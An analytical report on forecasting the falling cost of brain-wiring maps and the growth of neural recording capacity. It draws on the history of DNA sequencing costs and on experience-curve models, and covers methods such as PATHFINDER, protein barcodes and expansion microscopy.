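Sequencing is the closest precedent for brain mapping in this data. Both began as slow, expensive laboratory work for specialists, much of it publicly funded. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked its sequencing centres' spending since 2001. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, by Kris Wetterstrand and Jonathan LoTempio, gives the full series, which starts at $95 million per human genome in September 2001 and ends at $562 in May 2022.

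The decline was very uneven. According to NHGRI, the figures up to October 2007 are for the older Sanger method, and those from January 2008 are for "next-generation" machines, which read very many short fragments at once. The cost fell 95% in the year after October 2007, from $7.1 million to about $343,000. By January 2012 it was $7,666, and over the next ten years it fell by only about 22% a year.

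Farmer and Lafond found very high volatility for sequencing using data from 2001 to 2013, but about two thirds of the variance comes from the year after October 2007. The table shows what their method would have forecast just before the change and again six years later. It uses prices not adjusted for inflation and Farmer and Lafond's usual autocorrelation of 0.63.

| Forecast made in | Average yearly fall until then | Forecast for | Median forecast | 95% range | Actual cost |
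|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | 35% | October 2013 | $536,000 | $67,000 to $4.3 million | $5,096 |
| October 2013 | 56% | May 2022 | $4.50 | Under 1 cent to $50,000 | $562 |

The 2007 forecast was about 100 times too high, and the actual cost was far outside its range. Costs had changed at a fairly steady rate, so the formula gave a fairly narrow range, and nothing in six years of Sanger prices could have shown that another method was about to replace it. The 2013 forecast was about 125 times too low because it treated a one-off change as part of the normal trend. The actual cost was within the range, but only because the range had become too wide to be of much use.

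A smooth cost record for brain mapping is therefore weak evidence that future costs will be predictable. A new method could make maps affordable much sooner than the trend implies. If the record already includes a sharp drop from a new method, extrapolating it could be far too optimistic. Had the 2001–2013 trend in genome sequencing costs continued, sequencing a genome would have cost less than a dollar by 2024. That year, the sequencing company Illumina claimed it could sequence one for as little as $200, according to the trade publication Front Line Genomics.

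What counts as sequencing a genome changed along with the method. For the Sanger years, NHGRI assumes that a laboratory reads each part of the genome six times on average. For most of the newer machines, which produce shorter reads, it assumes 30 times. For the later figures, it also assumes "re-sequencing", in which laboratories use an existing reference genome to analyze each new one. Assembling a genome without a reference would require still more reading. NHGRI's figures exclude quality control, the development of new technology, and most of the analysis after sequencing, including assembly and interpretation.

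These choices suit an institute managing its sequencing centres, but they make the curve a poor guide to the cost of doing something for the first time. The Human Genome Project, which produced the reference genome, had an approved cost of $3 billion. The curve starts at $95 million, an estimate of production costs made after years of investment in laboratories and methods. Mapping the first human brain would be more like the Human Genome Project than like the production sequencing that the curve tracks.

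### Does making more cause the price to fall?

Wright's law is often interpreted as learning by doing, meaning that people who make more of something get better at making it. Nordhaus criticized this interpretation in a 2014 article, *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*. One problem is reverse causality, since cheaper products sell in larger numbers.

Fitting Wright's law to past data can suggest that experience lowers costs when it doesn't. Suppose advances elsewhere lower a product's log cost by 0.10 a year, and experience contributes nothing. Demand would grow by 0.04 a year if prices stayed the same, and buyers respond to each 1% fall in price by buying about 2% more. Production then grows by 0.04 + 2 × 0.10, or 0.24 a year, and cumulative production eventually grows at the same rate. An analyst who fits Wright's law to these figures will find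 an exponent of −0.10/0.24, or about −0.42, which implies that cost falls by 25% with every doubling of cumulative production. But a funder who paid for an extra doubling would not lower the cost, because all of the decline comes from advances elsewhere.

Something similar may have happened in sequencing. NHGRI's budget for its sequencing centres fell from about $124 million in 2007 to about $110 million in 2011, while the cost per genome fell more than 900-fold. The centres could buy hundreds of times as much sequencing with almost the same money, so much of the growth in output must have resulted from lower costs. Experience may still have lowered costs, especially at the companies that made the machines, but a plot of cost against output could not show by how much.

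The Second World War offers a cleaner test. For *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) collected a large body of data on American military production. Price had little effect on wartime demand, so reverse causality is much less of a problem. INET Oxford, where Lafond and Farmer work, adds that production rose and then fell during the war, whereas in peacetime production, cumulative production and time usually all rise together. The three differed enough during the war for the researchers to estimate the effect of each.

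"Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?", a study of US military production in the Second World War, found that growing experience and a general time trend contributed roughly equally to the fall in costs. This is good evidence that demand can push costs down, and that a simple experience curve overstates its effect. It is less clear how far the equal split applies elsewhere. Wartime factories made large numbers of similar items, so workers and managers had many chances to improve a repeated task. A laboratory that maps one brain region and then redesigns its equipment has fewer such chances.

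### Improvement without a market

Costs can also fall with little commercial production. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2015 article by J. L. Funk and C. L. Magee, *Rapid Improvements with No Commercial Production*, as showing that technologies can improve significantly before much production experience has accumulated. They also cite a 2016 study by Magee and others that measured experience by yearly patent output. In fields where patent output did not grow exponentially, costs still fell exponentially over time, so they followed the time trend but not the experience curve.

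Connectomics is in much the same position. Laboratories make brain maps for research, and there is no mass market for them. Some of the inputs, such as microscopes, data storage and processors, do have commercial markets, and their prices may follow experience curves. But forecasters have almost no production history for the finished maps. Lafond and colleagues had to leave DNA sequencing out of their test for the same reason. Forecasters of brain-map prices are therefore more likely to rely on the time trend, and they can't assume that a large order would lower the price in the way wartime orders lowered the price of weapons.

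When a technology has no cost history, forecasters can ask experts about its design instead of its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method for doing this, published by Sievert and others in 2024. Experts rate how complex each component is and how much customisation it needs, and the researchers match these ratings to the experience rates of known technologies with similar traits. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. All three are energy technologies with established markets, so this is only modest evidence that the method would work for a laboratory procedure.

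Even with a well-chosen experience rate, a forecaster must decide whose experience counts. *The structure of technological learning* examines this problem for electrolysers, which use electricity to split water. Different assumptions about how far experience spreads between regions and between versions of the technology gave materially different cost projections, even with the same experience rate. In connectomics, a forecaster would have to decide how much mapping fly brains helps a laboratory learn to map a human brain.

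## How fast is the cost of mapping a brain's wiring falling?

The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen by about 13% a year since the 1980s. If that continues, a map of a whole mouse brain will cost $1 billion in the late 2030s, and a map of a human brain will cost $100 billion in the late 2050s. Some people in the field expect costs to fall much faster, with a mouse map costing about $100 million in roughly five years. They have good reason to, since most of the expense is proofreading, which software is beginning to take over. But a human map faces other obstacles, and there is too little cost data to predict a precise date for either map.

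### Which step costs the most?

Mapping a brain with an electron microscope involves preserving the tissue, sectioning it, imaging it, tracing its wiring and proofreading the result. Some laboratories photograph the face of a block of tissue and shave off one layer at a time, instead of cutting all the sections first. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are about 50 nanometres wide, so researchers usually want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) of 10 to 20 nanometres. At 10 nanometres, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 500 million billion voxels. Twenty of the fastest electron microscopes, which scan with 91 beams at once, would need about four years of continuous work to image it. Advanced microscopes cost between $0.5 million and $10 million each.

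Tracing neurons through so many images is difficult. An axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 images spaced 20 nanometres apart, so even a very low error rate spoils many neurons. When the software makes a mistake, it either splits one neuron into several pieces or merges two into one.

*Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report by the British research charity Wellcome, estimated that proofreading a whole mouse brain might take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) gives the report's prices as $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. Payne's *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (2024) adds a step between the two, alignment and tracing, at $400 million a year for two years. Payne, who works at E11 Bio, a non-profit developing a cheaper method, writes that proofreading accounts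 for more than 95% of the total, but by these figures its share is 86% to 95%.

The cost of one mouse neuron is harder to estimate. Zanichelli and colleagues report that proofreading the local axon of a single pyramidal cell, a large, heavily branched neuron in the cortex, takes about 40 hours. That is $400 of labour at $10 an hour, and a customer might pay a reconstruction service $500 to $1,000. Schons uses about $1,000 per rodent neuron. But a mouse has about 70 million neurons, so at $1,000 each the proofreading would cost $70 billion, more than three times the top of Wellcome's range. Wellcome's 100,000 person-years work out to only about three hours per neuron, so the $1,000 figure probably applies to the hardest neurons rather than the average one.

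The cost of proofreading also depends on wages. Zanichelli and colleagues cite the same Wellcome report for a proofreading cost of "upwards of $1 billion". At $10 an hour, 100,000 person-years would cost about $2 billion, so different wages could explain much of the gap between their figure and the $7–21 billion.

### The cost record

Zanichelli and colleagues have compiled the best available series of costs per finished neuron, covering everything from tissue preparation to proofreading, in 2025 dollars. The first map of the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, published in 1986, cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron. Recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues give the $100 figure for larval zebrafish, while Schons gives it for fruit flies, so it is best treated as a rough figure for small brains in general.

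As a rough check, Schons puts the cost of recording and mapping a larval zebrafish at more than $10 million since 2019. The team recorded 70,000 neurons, so that is about $140 per neuron. The true cost of the map could be lower, because this figure includes the recordings, or higher, because the proofreading wasn't finished.

The cost per neuron fell from $16,500 in 1986 to $100 in 2024, a 165-fold fall over 38 years. In natural logarithms, the drift is −5.1/38, or −0.134 a year, so the cost falls by about 13% a year and halves about every five years. The table shows when mapping a whole brain would fit within several budgets at this rate, assuming 70 million neurons in a mouse and 86 billion in a human.

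| Map and budget | Cost needed per neuron | Date, starting from $100 in 2024 | Date, starting from $1,000 in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse, $1 billion | $14 | 2038 | 2055 |
| Human, $100 billion | $1.16 | 2057 | 2074 |
| Human, $10 billion | $0.12 | 2074 | 2091 |
| Human, $1 billion | $0.012 | 2091 | 2108 |

A tenfold difference in the starting cost shifts the projected date by about 17 years. For the mouse, Wellcome's estimate is a better starting point than either column because it was at least made for a mouse. With Payne's figure for alignment and tracing, the whole project comes to roughly $8 billion to $22 billion in 2023, or about $115 to $315 per neuron. The trend would then bring the cost of a mouse map down to $1 billion between 2038 and 2046. Wellcome recommended treating a whole mouse connectome as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years (2033 to 2038), but made this conditional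 on investment in better technology.

A budget of $100 billion for a human map is also generous. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the materials published with Zanichelli and colleagues' report, puts global funding for basic neuroscience at roughly $0.5 billion a year over the past two decades. At that rate, the map would take about 200 years of funding.

### How far off could the trend be?

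Farmer and Lafond's error formula also uses the length of the record, which is 38 years, and the volatility, K. But the series covers only three large projects (worm, fly and zebrafish) plus some expert estimates, which isn't enough to calculate K, so a forecaster has to use a value from another technology.

Solar modules are one possible comparison, because their cost fell at a similar rate, and their volatility was 0.15. DNA sequencing is a more similar technology, and its volatility was 0.83. With Farmer and Lafond's usual autocorrelation of 0.63, one standard deviation in the forecast cost of a mouse map in 2038 is a factor of about 2.5 in either direction if brain mapping resembles solar modules, and about 150 if it resembles sequencing.

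The table gives the chance that each map will cost no more than its budget in a given year, starting from $100 per neuron in 2024.

| Map and borrowed volatility | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse for $1 billion, solar | 1% | 58% | 87% | 98% |
| Mouse for $1 billion, sequencing | 35% | 52% | 58% | 64% |
| Human for $100 billion, solar | Under 1% | 1% | 24% | 80% |
| Human for $100 billion, sequencing | 10% | 33% | 45% | 56% |

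The rows based on sequencing show little more than that a method like the one from 2008 could arrive at any time, or that costs could stall. The rows based on solar modules look more useful, but only if progress in connectomics is as smooth as it was in solar. They also depend on the $100 starting cost. Starting from $1,000 instead would cut the chance of a $1 billion mouse map in 2040 from 58% to about 2%.

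Even these ranges don't account for the most serious problem, which is that the series covers different species, from a worm with about 300 neurons to flies and fish. Proofreading a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, according to Schons, while a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. A forecaster who extends the line to mice assumes that the change of species doesn't affect the trend.

The standard for a finished map has changed too. The first worm map combined images from several animals, and researchers traced every branch by hand. *Autoproof* (2025), a paper on automating corrections, explains that nobody can guarantee that a whole modern reconstruction is correct, so proofreaders aim for a chosen level of completeness. Two projects' costs per proofread neuron can therefore reflect different levels of completeness. Zanichelli and colleagues themselves write that a precise historical trendline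 for reconstruction methods isn't currently feasible, because published results differ in computing power, image quality and what the researchers set out to reconstruct.

A comparison within one species avoids part of this problem. Jain and Lichtman (2026) note in *From Pixels to Minds* that the first worm connectome took a decade, whereas by 2021 researchers had completed eight in two years, which they call a forty-fold speedup. Over the 35 years from 1986, that is a fall of about 10% a year in the time per map. Cost may have fallen at a different rate, because the later teams may have been larger or better equipped. Still, the result is close enough to 13% to suggest that the long-run trend is not just an effect of switching species. If cost fell by 10% a year from $100, the $1 billion mouse map would arrive in about 2042 and the $100 billion human map in about 2066.

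### The case for a break in the trend

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030. On the historical trend, the cost wouldn't reach $1 until about 2058. Going from $100 to $1 in six years would require a fall of 54% a year, which is about the average fall in DNA sequencing costs between 2001 and 2013, when a new kind of machine replaced the old one. So the projection in effect assumes that connectomics will soon have a similar change of method.

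Schons makes the same bet for the mouse, describing a way to produce a full map in about five years for $100 million, or $1.43 per neuron. Later in the same essay, Schons estimates that a first mouse map would cost in the "low hundreds of millions" and that only later maps would cost tens of millions. Payne predicted in December 2024 that E11 Bio's method could cut the cost a hundredfold and produce a mouse map within five years. These forecasts rely on many of the same advances, namely PATHFINDER software, protein barcodes and expansion microscopy, so they are not really independent.

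#### PATHFINDER

Google Research and its collaborators released PATHFINDER in 2025. It splits the images into fragments of neurons and proposes many ways of joining them. A second neural network, which processes a larger region, then scores how plausible each proposed neuron's shape is. According to Schons, the network learned the shapes of real neurons from thousands of reconstructions that people had checked. It can therefore reject joins that look reasonable close up but would produce an impossible neuron, errors that people previously had to catch.

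In a volume of mouse cortex, the developers found that this raised proofreading throughput by up to 84 times compared with earlier estimates for a whole mouse brain. If the same improvement applied to all the proofreading in Wellcome's estimate, $7–21 billion would become about $80–250 million. But the test was favourable because it covered only axons in one region, in high-quality images. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that defects such as missing sections are a main cause of the errors that people have to fix, and a project that slices a whole brain will surely produce some. They also cite a smaller gain in another mouse dataset, where proofreading one type of hippocampal neuron became five times more efficient.

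PATHFINDER has also not yet made proofreading quick in practice. Januszewski and Jain (2026), two of Google's own connectomics researchers, report in *A connectomics milestone* that training on synthetic neurons has since made PATHFINDER faster and more accurate. But in September 2026 they wrote that verifying and annotating the neurons in a fruit fly's brain still takes years of human effort. Better tracing wouldn't remove the annotation work.

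#### Protein barcodes

E11 Bio wants to make neurons easier to tell apart. Its method, PRISM, uses genetic techniques to make each neuron produce a random combination of protein tags. Researchers then stain the tags with coloured antibodies in several rounds. Payne's demonstration used 18 tags, each either present or absent, which gives 2 to the power 18, or about 262,000, possible combinations. Two fragments with the same combination probably belong to the same neuron, even if a damaged section separates them. Ordinary tracing fails at such a gap because it depends on following the fibre continuously.

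Getting the barcodes into the cells is probably harder than having enough combinations of tags. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that with 25 tags, only about 10 million of a human brain's 80 billion neurons would share a barcode with a neuron they connect to, and their positions would help to tell those apart. Laboratories usually deliver the genes with viruses. The best virus that Zanichelli and colleagues mention for injection into the bloodstream reaches 5–20% of brain cells, but a complete map needs nearly all of them. The tags also have to spread evenly through each neuron, or the far end of an axon will seem to carry a different barcode from the cell body.

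E11 Bio plans to increase both the diversity of barcodes and the volume of tissue roughly tenfold every year, which would multiply the volume about 100,000-fold over five years. Payne's forecast is also E11 Bio's forecast about its own product, in a post that asks for partners. It deserves some weight because E11 Bio knows the method best, but probably less than a forecast from someone with no stake in the product.

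#### Expansion microscopy

Light microscopes are cheaper than electron microscopes, but they can't distinguish details smaller than about 200 nanometres. Expansion microscopy gets around this limit by enlarging the tissue. Researchers embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water, break down the proteins that hold the tissue together, and let it expand. They often repeat the process with a second gel. Synapses then become large enough to see with a light microscope. The tissue can also carry fluorescent labels for particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly can't show.

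Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues used this approach, which they call LICONN, to trace neurons and synapses in mouse brain tissue (*Light-microscopy-based dense connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, 2025). Zanichelli and colleagues give its resolution as about 20 nanometres across and 50 in depth, and rate its accuracy as comparable to that of the best electron microscopy. This is good evidence that expansion can replace electron microscopes for small samples.

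LICONN is weaker evidence about cost. It took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that speed one microscope would cover about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, and 20 microscopes would need more than 18 years to image a mouse brain, compared with four years for 20 of the fastest electron microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues argue that the speed was limited by the standard microscope the team used, not by the tissue preparation, so faster optics should help. LICONN also still requires proofreading. The team used tracing software developed for electron microscopy and then corrected the results by hand.

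#### Do the savings add up?

PATHFINDER alone can't produce a mouse map for $100 million, because even with proofreading down to $80–250 million, imaging and computing would still cost about $1 billion on the Wellcome figures. Payne expects expansion microscopy to cut imaging costs by a factor of 10, and more efficient software to cut tracing costs by a factor of 10 to 100. If both happened, imaging would cost about $30 million and tracing $8–80 million, bringing the total with proofreading to about $120–360 million.

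Schons's "low hundreds of millions" looks achievable if all three improvements work together at full scale, while $100 million requires nearly everything to go right. Nobody has yet shown the three working together on a large volume. The figures may also omit some costs. Payne notes that storing one mouse brain's raw images in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, so software would have to compress the data as it arrives. Zanichelli and colleagues report that existing methods can shrink such images 128-fold without harming the reconstruction, which would reduce the storage cost to around $8 million.

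A $1 billion mouse map is a much easier target. The cost would have to fall from $8–22 billion, a reduction of 8 to 22 times, and PATHFINDER's best result would almost achieve that alone. A well-funded project could therefore probably reach this price several years earlier than the trend implies.

### What laboratories have mapped so far

Nobody has published a connectome of a whole mouse brain. The largest brain map by number of neurons, which Januszewski and Jain announced in September 2026, covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. It has more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, and a ten-year partnership between Google and the Janelia Research Campus produced it. A mouse has over 400 times as many neurons. Google's researchers and their partners have also released a preliminary dataset that combines activity and structure for a larval zebrafish. They are still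 working on a fully proofread zebrafish map and mapping part of a mouse brain.

The largest piece of mouse brain mapped so far is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the whole. In 1979 Francis Crick gave a wiring diagram of this volume as an example of the impossible, and Princeton University (2025) announced that the diagram was now complete. But Zanichelli and colleagues report that proofreaders had fully corrected only about 1,700 of its roughly 100,000 neurons. The announcement is defensible, but a forecaster who took it to mean a finished map would badly underestimate the cost of finishing one. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, or a millionth of a brain. It contains about 16,000 cells, and the original release included 104 that experts had proofread, which took more than 3.5 hours each.

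The next large step, mapping a whole mouse brain, has public funding. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched BRAIN CONNECTS in 2023. According to Schons, the programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain (about 17 cubic millimetres) by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete mouse map by 2033. In Britain, Wellcome awarded a grant in 2024 to *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology*, which plans to move from the first complete vertebrate brains to the mouse. These schedules fit a mouse map in the mid-2030s better than one in 2030. But they predate PATHFINDER, and public programmes don't usually plan around breakthroughs.

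### From a mouse to a human

A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain but about 2,400 times the volume, so there is roughly twice as much tissue to image per neuron. Forecasts for the human brain that use cost per neuron are therefore slightly optimistic. At the historical rate of decline, correcting for this factor of two would add about five years.

Schons scales the mouse estimate up by a factor of 1,000 and gets about $100 billion for the first human map and tens of billions for each later one, at today's prices for microscopes and storage. The estimate already assumes that software does almost all the proofreading. So a break in the trend would bring the $100 billion map forward from 2057 to around 2030. If the cost reached $1 per neuron in 2030 and then resumed falling by 13% a year, a human map would cost $10 billion in about 2046 and $1 billion in about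 2063.

Estimating the cost of electron microscopy from the number of microscopes needed gives a similar figure. At the speed of today's 91-beam machines, imaging a human brain would take about 190,000 microscope-years. If each machine lasts four years, the project needs nearly 48,000 of them. At Zanichelli and colleagues' prices, with about as much again for maintenance, they would cost between $50 billion and $950 billion. An estimate on the order of $100 billion is therefore reasonable but towards the low end.

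Expansion microscopy could be far cheaper. Imaging a brain with LICONN's existing microscope would take about 900,000 microscope-years. A faster design called ExA-SPIM captures voxels about 56 times as quickly, but doesn't yet have the resolution to trace every neuron. If engineers could combine its speed with LICONN's preparation, the total would fall to about 16,000 microscope-years. At up to $250,000 per microscope, enough microscopes to finish in one year would cost perhaps $4 billion. Someone would still have to cut the brain into about 1.2 million blocks of a cubic millimetre and expand every block without distorting it. Zanichelli and colleagues note that nobody has tried expansion at close to this scale.

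The $4 billion covers only the microscopes, and a connectome also needs human proofreading. Schons puts PATHFINDER's proofreading rate at 67,200 cubic microns of tissue per hour. If that means an hour of a proofreader's time, a mouse brain would need about 7 million hours, which is affordable at around $75 million if proofreaders earn $10 an hour. A human brain would need about 18 billion hours and cost about $180 billion. Software would have to cut the remaining human work by a further factor of 50 or more to bring the cost of a human map close to $4 billion.

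That could happen, since proofreading is a software problem and AI is improving quickly. Protein barcodes are less likely to help, because neurons have to make them while alive, so a human donor would need gene delivery to nearly every neuron before death. A project that couldn't do this would have to trace human neurons by their shape, as PATHFINDER does, with almost no one checking the traces.

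## How fast is the recording of brain activity improving?

Unlike imaging preserved tissue, which can take as long as necessary, neural recording has to keep up with the activity of a living brain without injuring the animal. Even so, the amount of data that the best recordings capture each second has grown by roughly 20% to 30% a year. At that rate, recording a whole mouse brain would become possible in about 25 to 55 years, and a whole human brain in 55 to 95. Growth probably won't continue that far, because neither light nor electrodes can reach most of a mammal's brain. Researchers who want to emulate a mouse or human brain will therefore have to infer much of what its neurons do from their wiring and chemistry. The evidence that this can work comes from a few circuits in small animals.

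### Three ways to record single neurons

Electrodes pick up spikes, the brief voltage changes that nearby neurons produce when they fire, and can time each one to within a millisecond. An electrode array puts many recording sites on a chip or a needle. One site often picks up several neurons, so software has to tell their spikes apart by shape. That can take 10,000 to 40,000 samples a second, according to *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* (Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues, 2013). Electrodes also miss neurons that aren't close by, and each needle damages tissue as it goes in.

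Calcium imaging detects the calcium that flows into a neuron when it fires. Researchers genetically engineer neurons to make a protein that fluoresces when it binds calcium, then film the brain, usually through a window in the skull. One microscope can follow a huge number of neurons, but the glow lasts longer than the spike that caused it. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the glow takes about 150 milliseconds to fade by half with one indicator and about 40 milliseconds with a newer one. Spikes a few milliseconds apart therefore blur together, no matter how fast the camera is.

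Voltage imaging uses indicators that respond directly to the voltage across the cell membrane, so it can show individual spikes. The signal is weak because the indicators sit only in the thin membrane and their brightness changes by 2–50%, compared with more than 1,000% for the best calcium indicators. Researchers compensate with brighter light, which damages cells, so most sessions last only minutes.

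Neuron count, speed and duration trade off because most microscopes that image deep tissue scan a laser from point to point. Doubling the number of neurons halves the time the laser spends on each one, so researchers must accept a noisier signal or sample each neuron less often. A stronger laser would help, but it bleaches the indicator and harms the cells sooner. In mice, one team filmed about a million neurons twice a second, while another used voltage imaging to follow just over 300 neurons at 400 frames a second for more than 20 minutes. Both methods produce their sharpest images only when the mouse's head is still or nearly still. A microscope light enough for a mouse to carry records only about 1,000 neurons.

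### How quickly have the numbers grown?

In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording surveyed decades of electrode recordings and found that the number of neurons recorded at once was doubling about every seven years (Musacchio 2026, *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*). The physics review *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) gives the doubling time as 7.4 years, plus or minus 0.4.

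Later estimates of the doubling time are mostly shorter. The xcorr blog post *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) cites an update by Stevenson that put it at 6 years. The post then fits new models to data released with *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (Urai, Doiron and colleagues, 2021). A model that gives more weight to large, recent recordings produced an estimate of 4.5 years, and one in which growth itself accelerates produced 3.6 years. Stevenson redid the analysis and got 4.5 to 5.6 years, depending on the assumptions, although the Stevenson Lab's web page *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording* still gives about seven years.

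These estimates differ because growth has sped up. The usual straight-line fit gives a 1960s recording as much weight as a recent one, so it describes the average pace over the whole period. The recent pace matters more for forecasting. But a model with an extra parameter for acceleration could be fitting noise, as Nordhaus's combined law did in the cost forecasts.

A rough check favours the faster estimates. Marblestone and colleagues put electrode recordings at about 250 neurons in 2013. Doubling every 7.4 years would have raised that to about 770 by 2025, but Zanichelli and colleagues report hundreds to a few thousand. The larger numbers come from using several probes in one animal.

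For imaging, xcorr estimated a doubling time of just under two years and warned that new data could change the estimate a lot. The post attributes the speed to phone cameras and telecommunications, which created a mass market for good light sensors and made them very cheap. Neuroscientists could never have created that market themselves.

Zanichelli and colleagues account for how often each neuron is sampled by multiplying the number of neurons by the sampling rate, which they cap at 200 samples a second so that very fast electrodes don't distort the comparison. On this measure, recordings have improved about a hundredfold since 2008, or roughly 31% a year. An Allen Institute article from May 2026 says that researchers can record about 100 times as many neurons as they could 25 years ago. That growth is slower, but the figure leaves out improvements in sampling rate.

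### From a million neurons to a whole brain

Schons compares the 1980s, when electrodes could sample about five cells 200 times a second, with today's optical recordings of a million cells 20 times a second. The rate rose from about 1,000 to 20 million samples a second, a 20,000-fold increase in 40 years. Sampling every neuron 200 times a second would take 14 billion samples a second for a mouse and 17.2 trillion for a human. If the rate keeps growing by the same factor each year, the number of years needed to reach either target is the logarithm of the ratio between the target and current rates, divided by the yearly increase in the logarithm of the rate. The same kind of formula applies to costs.

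For a mouse, the required rate is 700 times today's. The natural logarithm of 700 is 6.55, and the logarithm of the rate grows by 0.248 a year, so reaching the required rate would take about 26 years. For a human, it would take about 55 years.

Schons's essay, however, rounds today's rate down to a million samples a second and the growth to 1,000-fold. This more than doubles the estimated wait for a mouse, to about 55 years, and raises the estimate for a human to about 96. The effect is so large because the rounding both makes past growth look slower and makes the remaining gap look wider.

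The unrounded figure has its own problem, which is that Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Schons, mostly describe the million-neuron recordings as running at 1 or 2 samples a second, and their highest figure is 6–10. The table adds one calculation that uses 2 samples a second and another that combines this starting point with the hundredfold growth since 2008.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Samples per second today | Years to whole mouse brain | Years to whole human brain |
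|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million cells at 20 samples a second | 28% | 20 million | 26 | 55 |
| Hundredfold growth since 2008, a million cells at 2 | 31% | 2 million | 33 | 59 |
| A million cells at 2 samples a second | 21% | 2 million | 47 | 84 |
| Schons's rounded figures | 19% | 1 million | 55 | 96 |

The third row gives the best-supported long-run growth rate, because its starting point matches the experiments and it covers four decades. But it compares only two points in time, and between them researchers switched from recording with electrodes to recording with light. As with DNA sequencing, the growth rate includes the effect of a change in method that may not happen again.

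Electrodes alone would take much longer. In a forum comment, the neurotechnology researcher Sumner Norman calls 10,000 neurons an optimistic starting point for today's electrodes. If the number of neurons recorded doubles every 7.4 years from there, recording every neuron would take about 95 years for a mouse and 170 for a human, or about 46 and 83 years if it doubles every 3.6 years.

The target of 200 samples a second may also be too low. Marblestone and colleagues use 1,000, because some neurons fire 500 times a second or faster and the exact timing of spikes can affect how connections change. Raising the target to 1,000 would add six to nine years to each wait in the table, which is a modest delay compared with the obstacles that a growth rate leaves out.

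### Why the trend may stop

According to Marblestone and colleagues, visible and near-infrared light typically travels only 25 to 200 micrometres through brain tissue before it scatters. Even at the top of that range, less than 1% of the light would cross a millimetre of tissue without scattering. Only about one photon in 70 billion would cross five millimetres, roughly the distance to the deepest parts of a mouse brain.

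Microscopists can image deeper by using infrared lasers whose light excites the indicator only where two or three photons arrive almost together. Two-photon microscopes reach 0.6–0.8 millimetres into the cortex and three-photon microscopes reach 1–1.3 millimetres, whereas a human brain is about 93 millimetres high. Three-photon microscopes are also slower than two-photon microscopes and heat the tissue more.

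Much of the recent growth in the number of neurons recorded in mice came from imaging a wider area near the brain's surface. The largest glass windows that Zanichelli and colleagues describe replace the top of the skull and give access to an estimated 0.8 to 1.1 million neurons. The record of a million is therefore close to the total that such a window exposes. The other 69 million neurons are mostly deeper, so recording them would require a different kind of progress than imaging a wider area.

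Heat also limits recording, because blood can carry it away from the brain only so fast. Marblestone and colleagues calculate that absorbing about 40 milliwatts would warm a mouse brain by 2°C, a rise that tissue can tolerate for hours. Divided among 75 million neurons, that leaves about half a nanowatt per neuron for whatever lasers or electronics the recording needs. They think the true limit is probably higher. Short recordings could also use more power, because tissue takes two or three minutes to warm up.

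Implanted devices could save power by compressing the data before sending it. A neuron that fires five times a second is silent most of the time, so describing its activity millisecond by millisecond takes about 45 bits a second instead of 1,000. Compression doesn't help with a neuron that fires 500 times a second. Even with compression, Marblestone and colleagues conclude that wireless sensors throughout the brain would need much more power-efficient electronics.

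Wired probes would take up too much space to record a whole human brain. A Neuropixels probe is a thin needle with hundreds of recording sites. In human surgery, a single probe has recorded up to about 100 neurons at once. At that rate, recording every neuron in the brain would take 860 million insertions.

Other methods might avoid some of these limits. Ultrasound penetrates soft tissue far better than light, and engineers have used it to power and read tiny implants in rodents' nerves and muscles. Researchers have also made proteins that make calcium detectable by ultrasound, but these take 3.5 seconds to reach half their full signal, and the images are too coarse to separate single neurons. Another proposal is to have each neuron record its activity in a molecule such as DNA, which researchers would read later. None of these methods has a track record from which to forecast whole-brain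 recording.

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that single-neuron recording of a whole human brain is permanently out of reach. "Permanently" is hard to justify, since a new physical method could make it possible. But people planning a project that needs a date can't rely on a method that nobody has demonstrated.

### What laboratories have recorded so far

As of September 2025, nobody had recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even with methods too slow to resolve single spikes. The table gives leading recordings that can distinguish individual neurons, as Zanichelli and colleagues report them.

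| Animal | Neurons | Leading recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About 150, at 1.7 samples a second |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Over 70,000 at about 1 a second; 25,000–33,000 at over 200 a second |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Upper third of the brain, at 8–12 a second |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 1 million, at 2 a second |
| Human | 86 billion | Up to about 100 from one probe, with millisecond timing |

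Recordings come closest to covering the whole brain in the larval zebrafish, because it is transparent. A team had already recorded about 80,000 of its neurons once a second in 2013, so coverage has hardly changed in 12 years, but speed has improved. Voltage imaging records 30,000 neurons 200 times a second, which gives about 6 million samples a second, three times as many as the million-neuron mouse recording. Recording the whole larval brain at that speed would require 20 million samples a second, which is four or five years away if growth continues at its rate since 2008. However, the voltage data come from only one fish, and the sessions are short.

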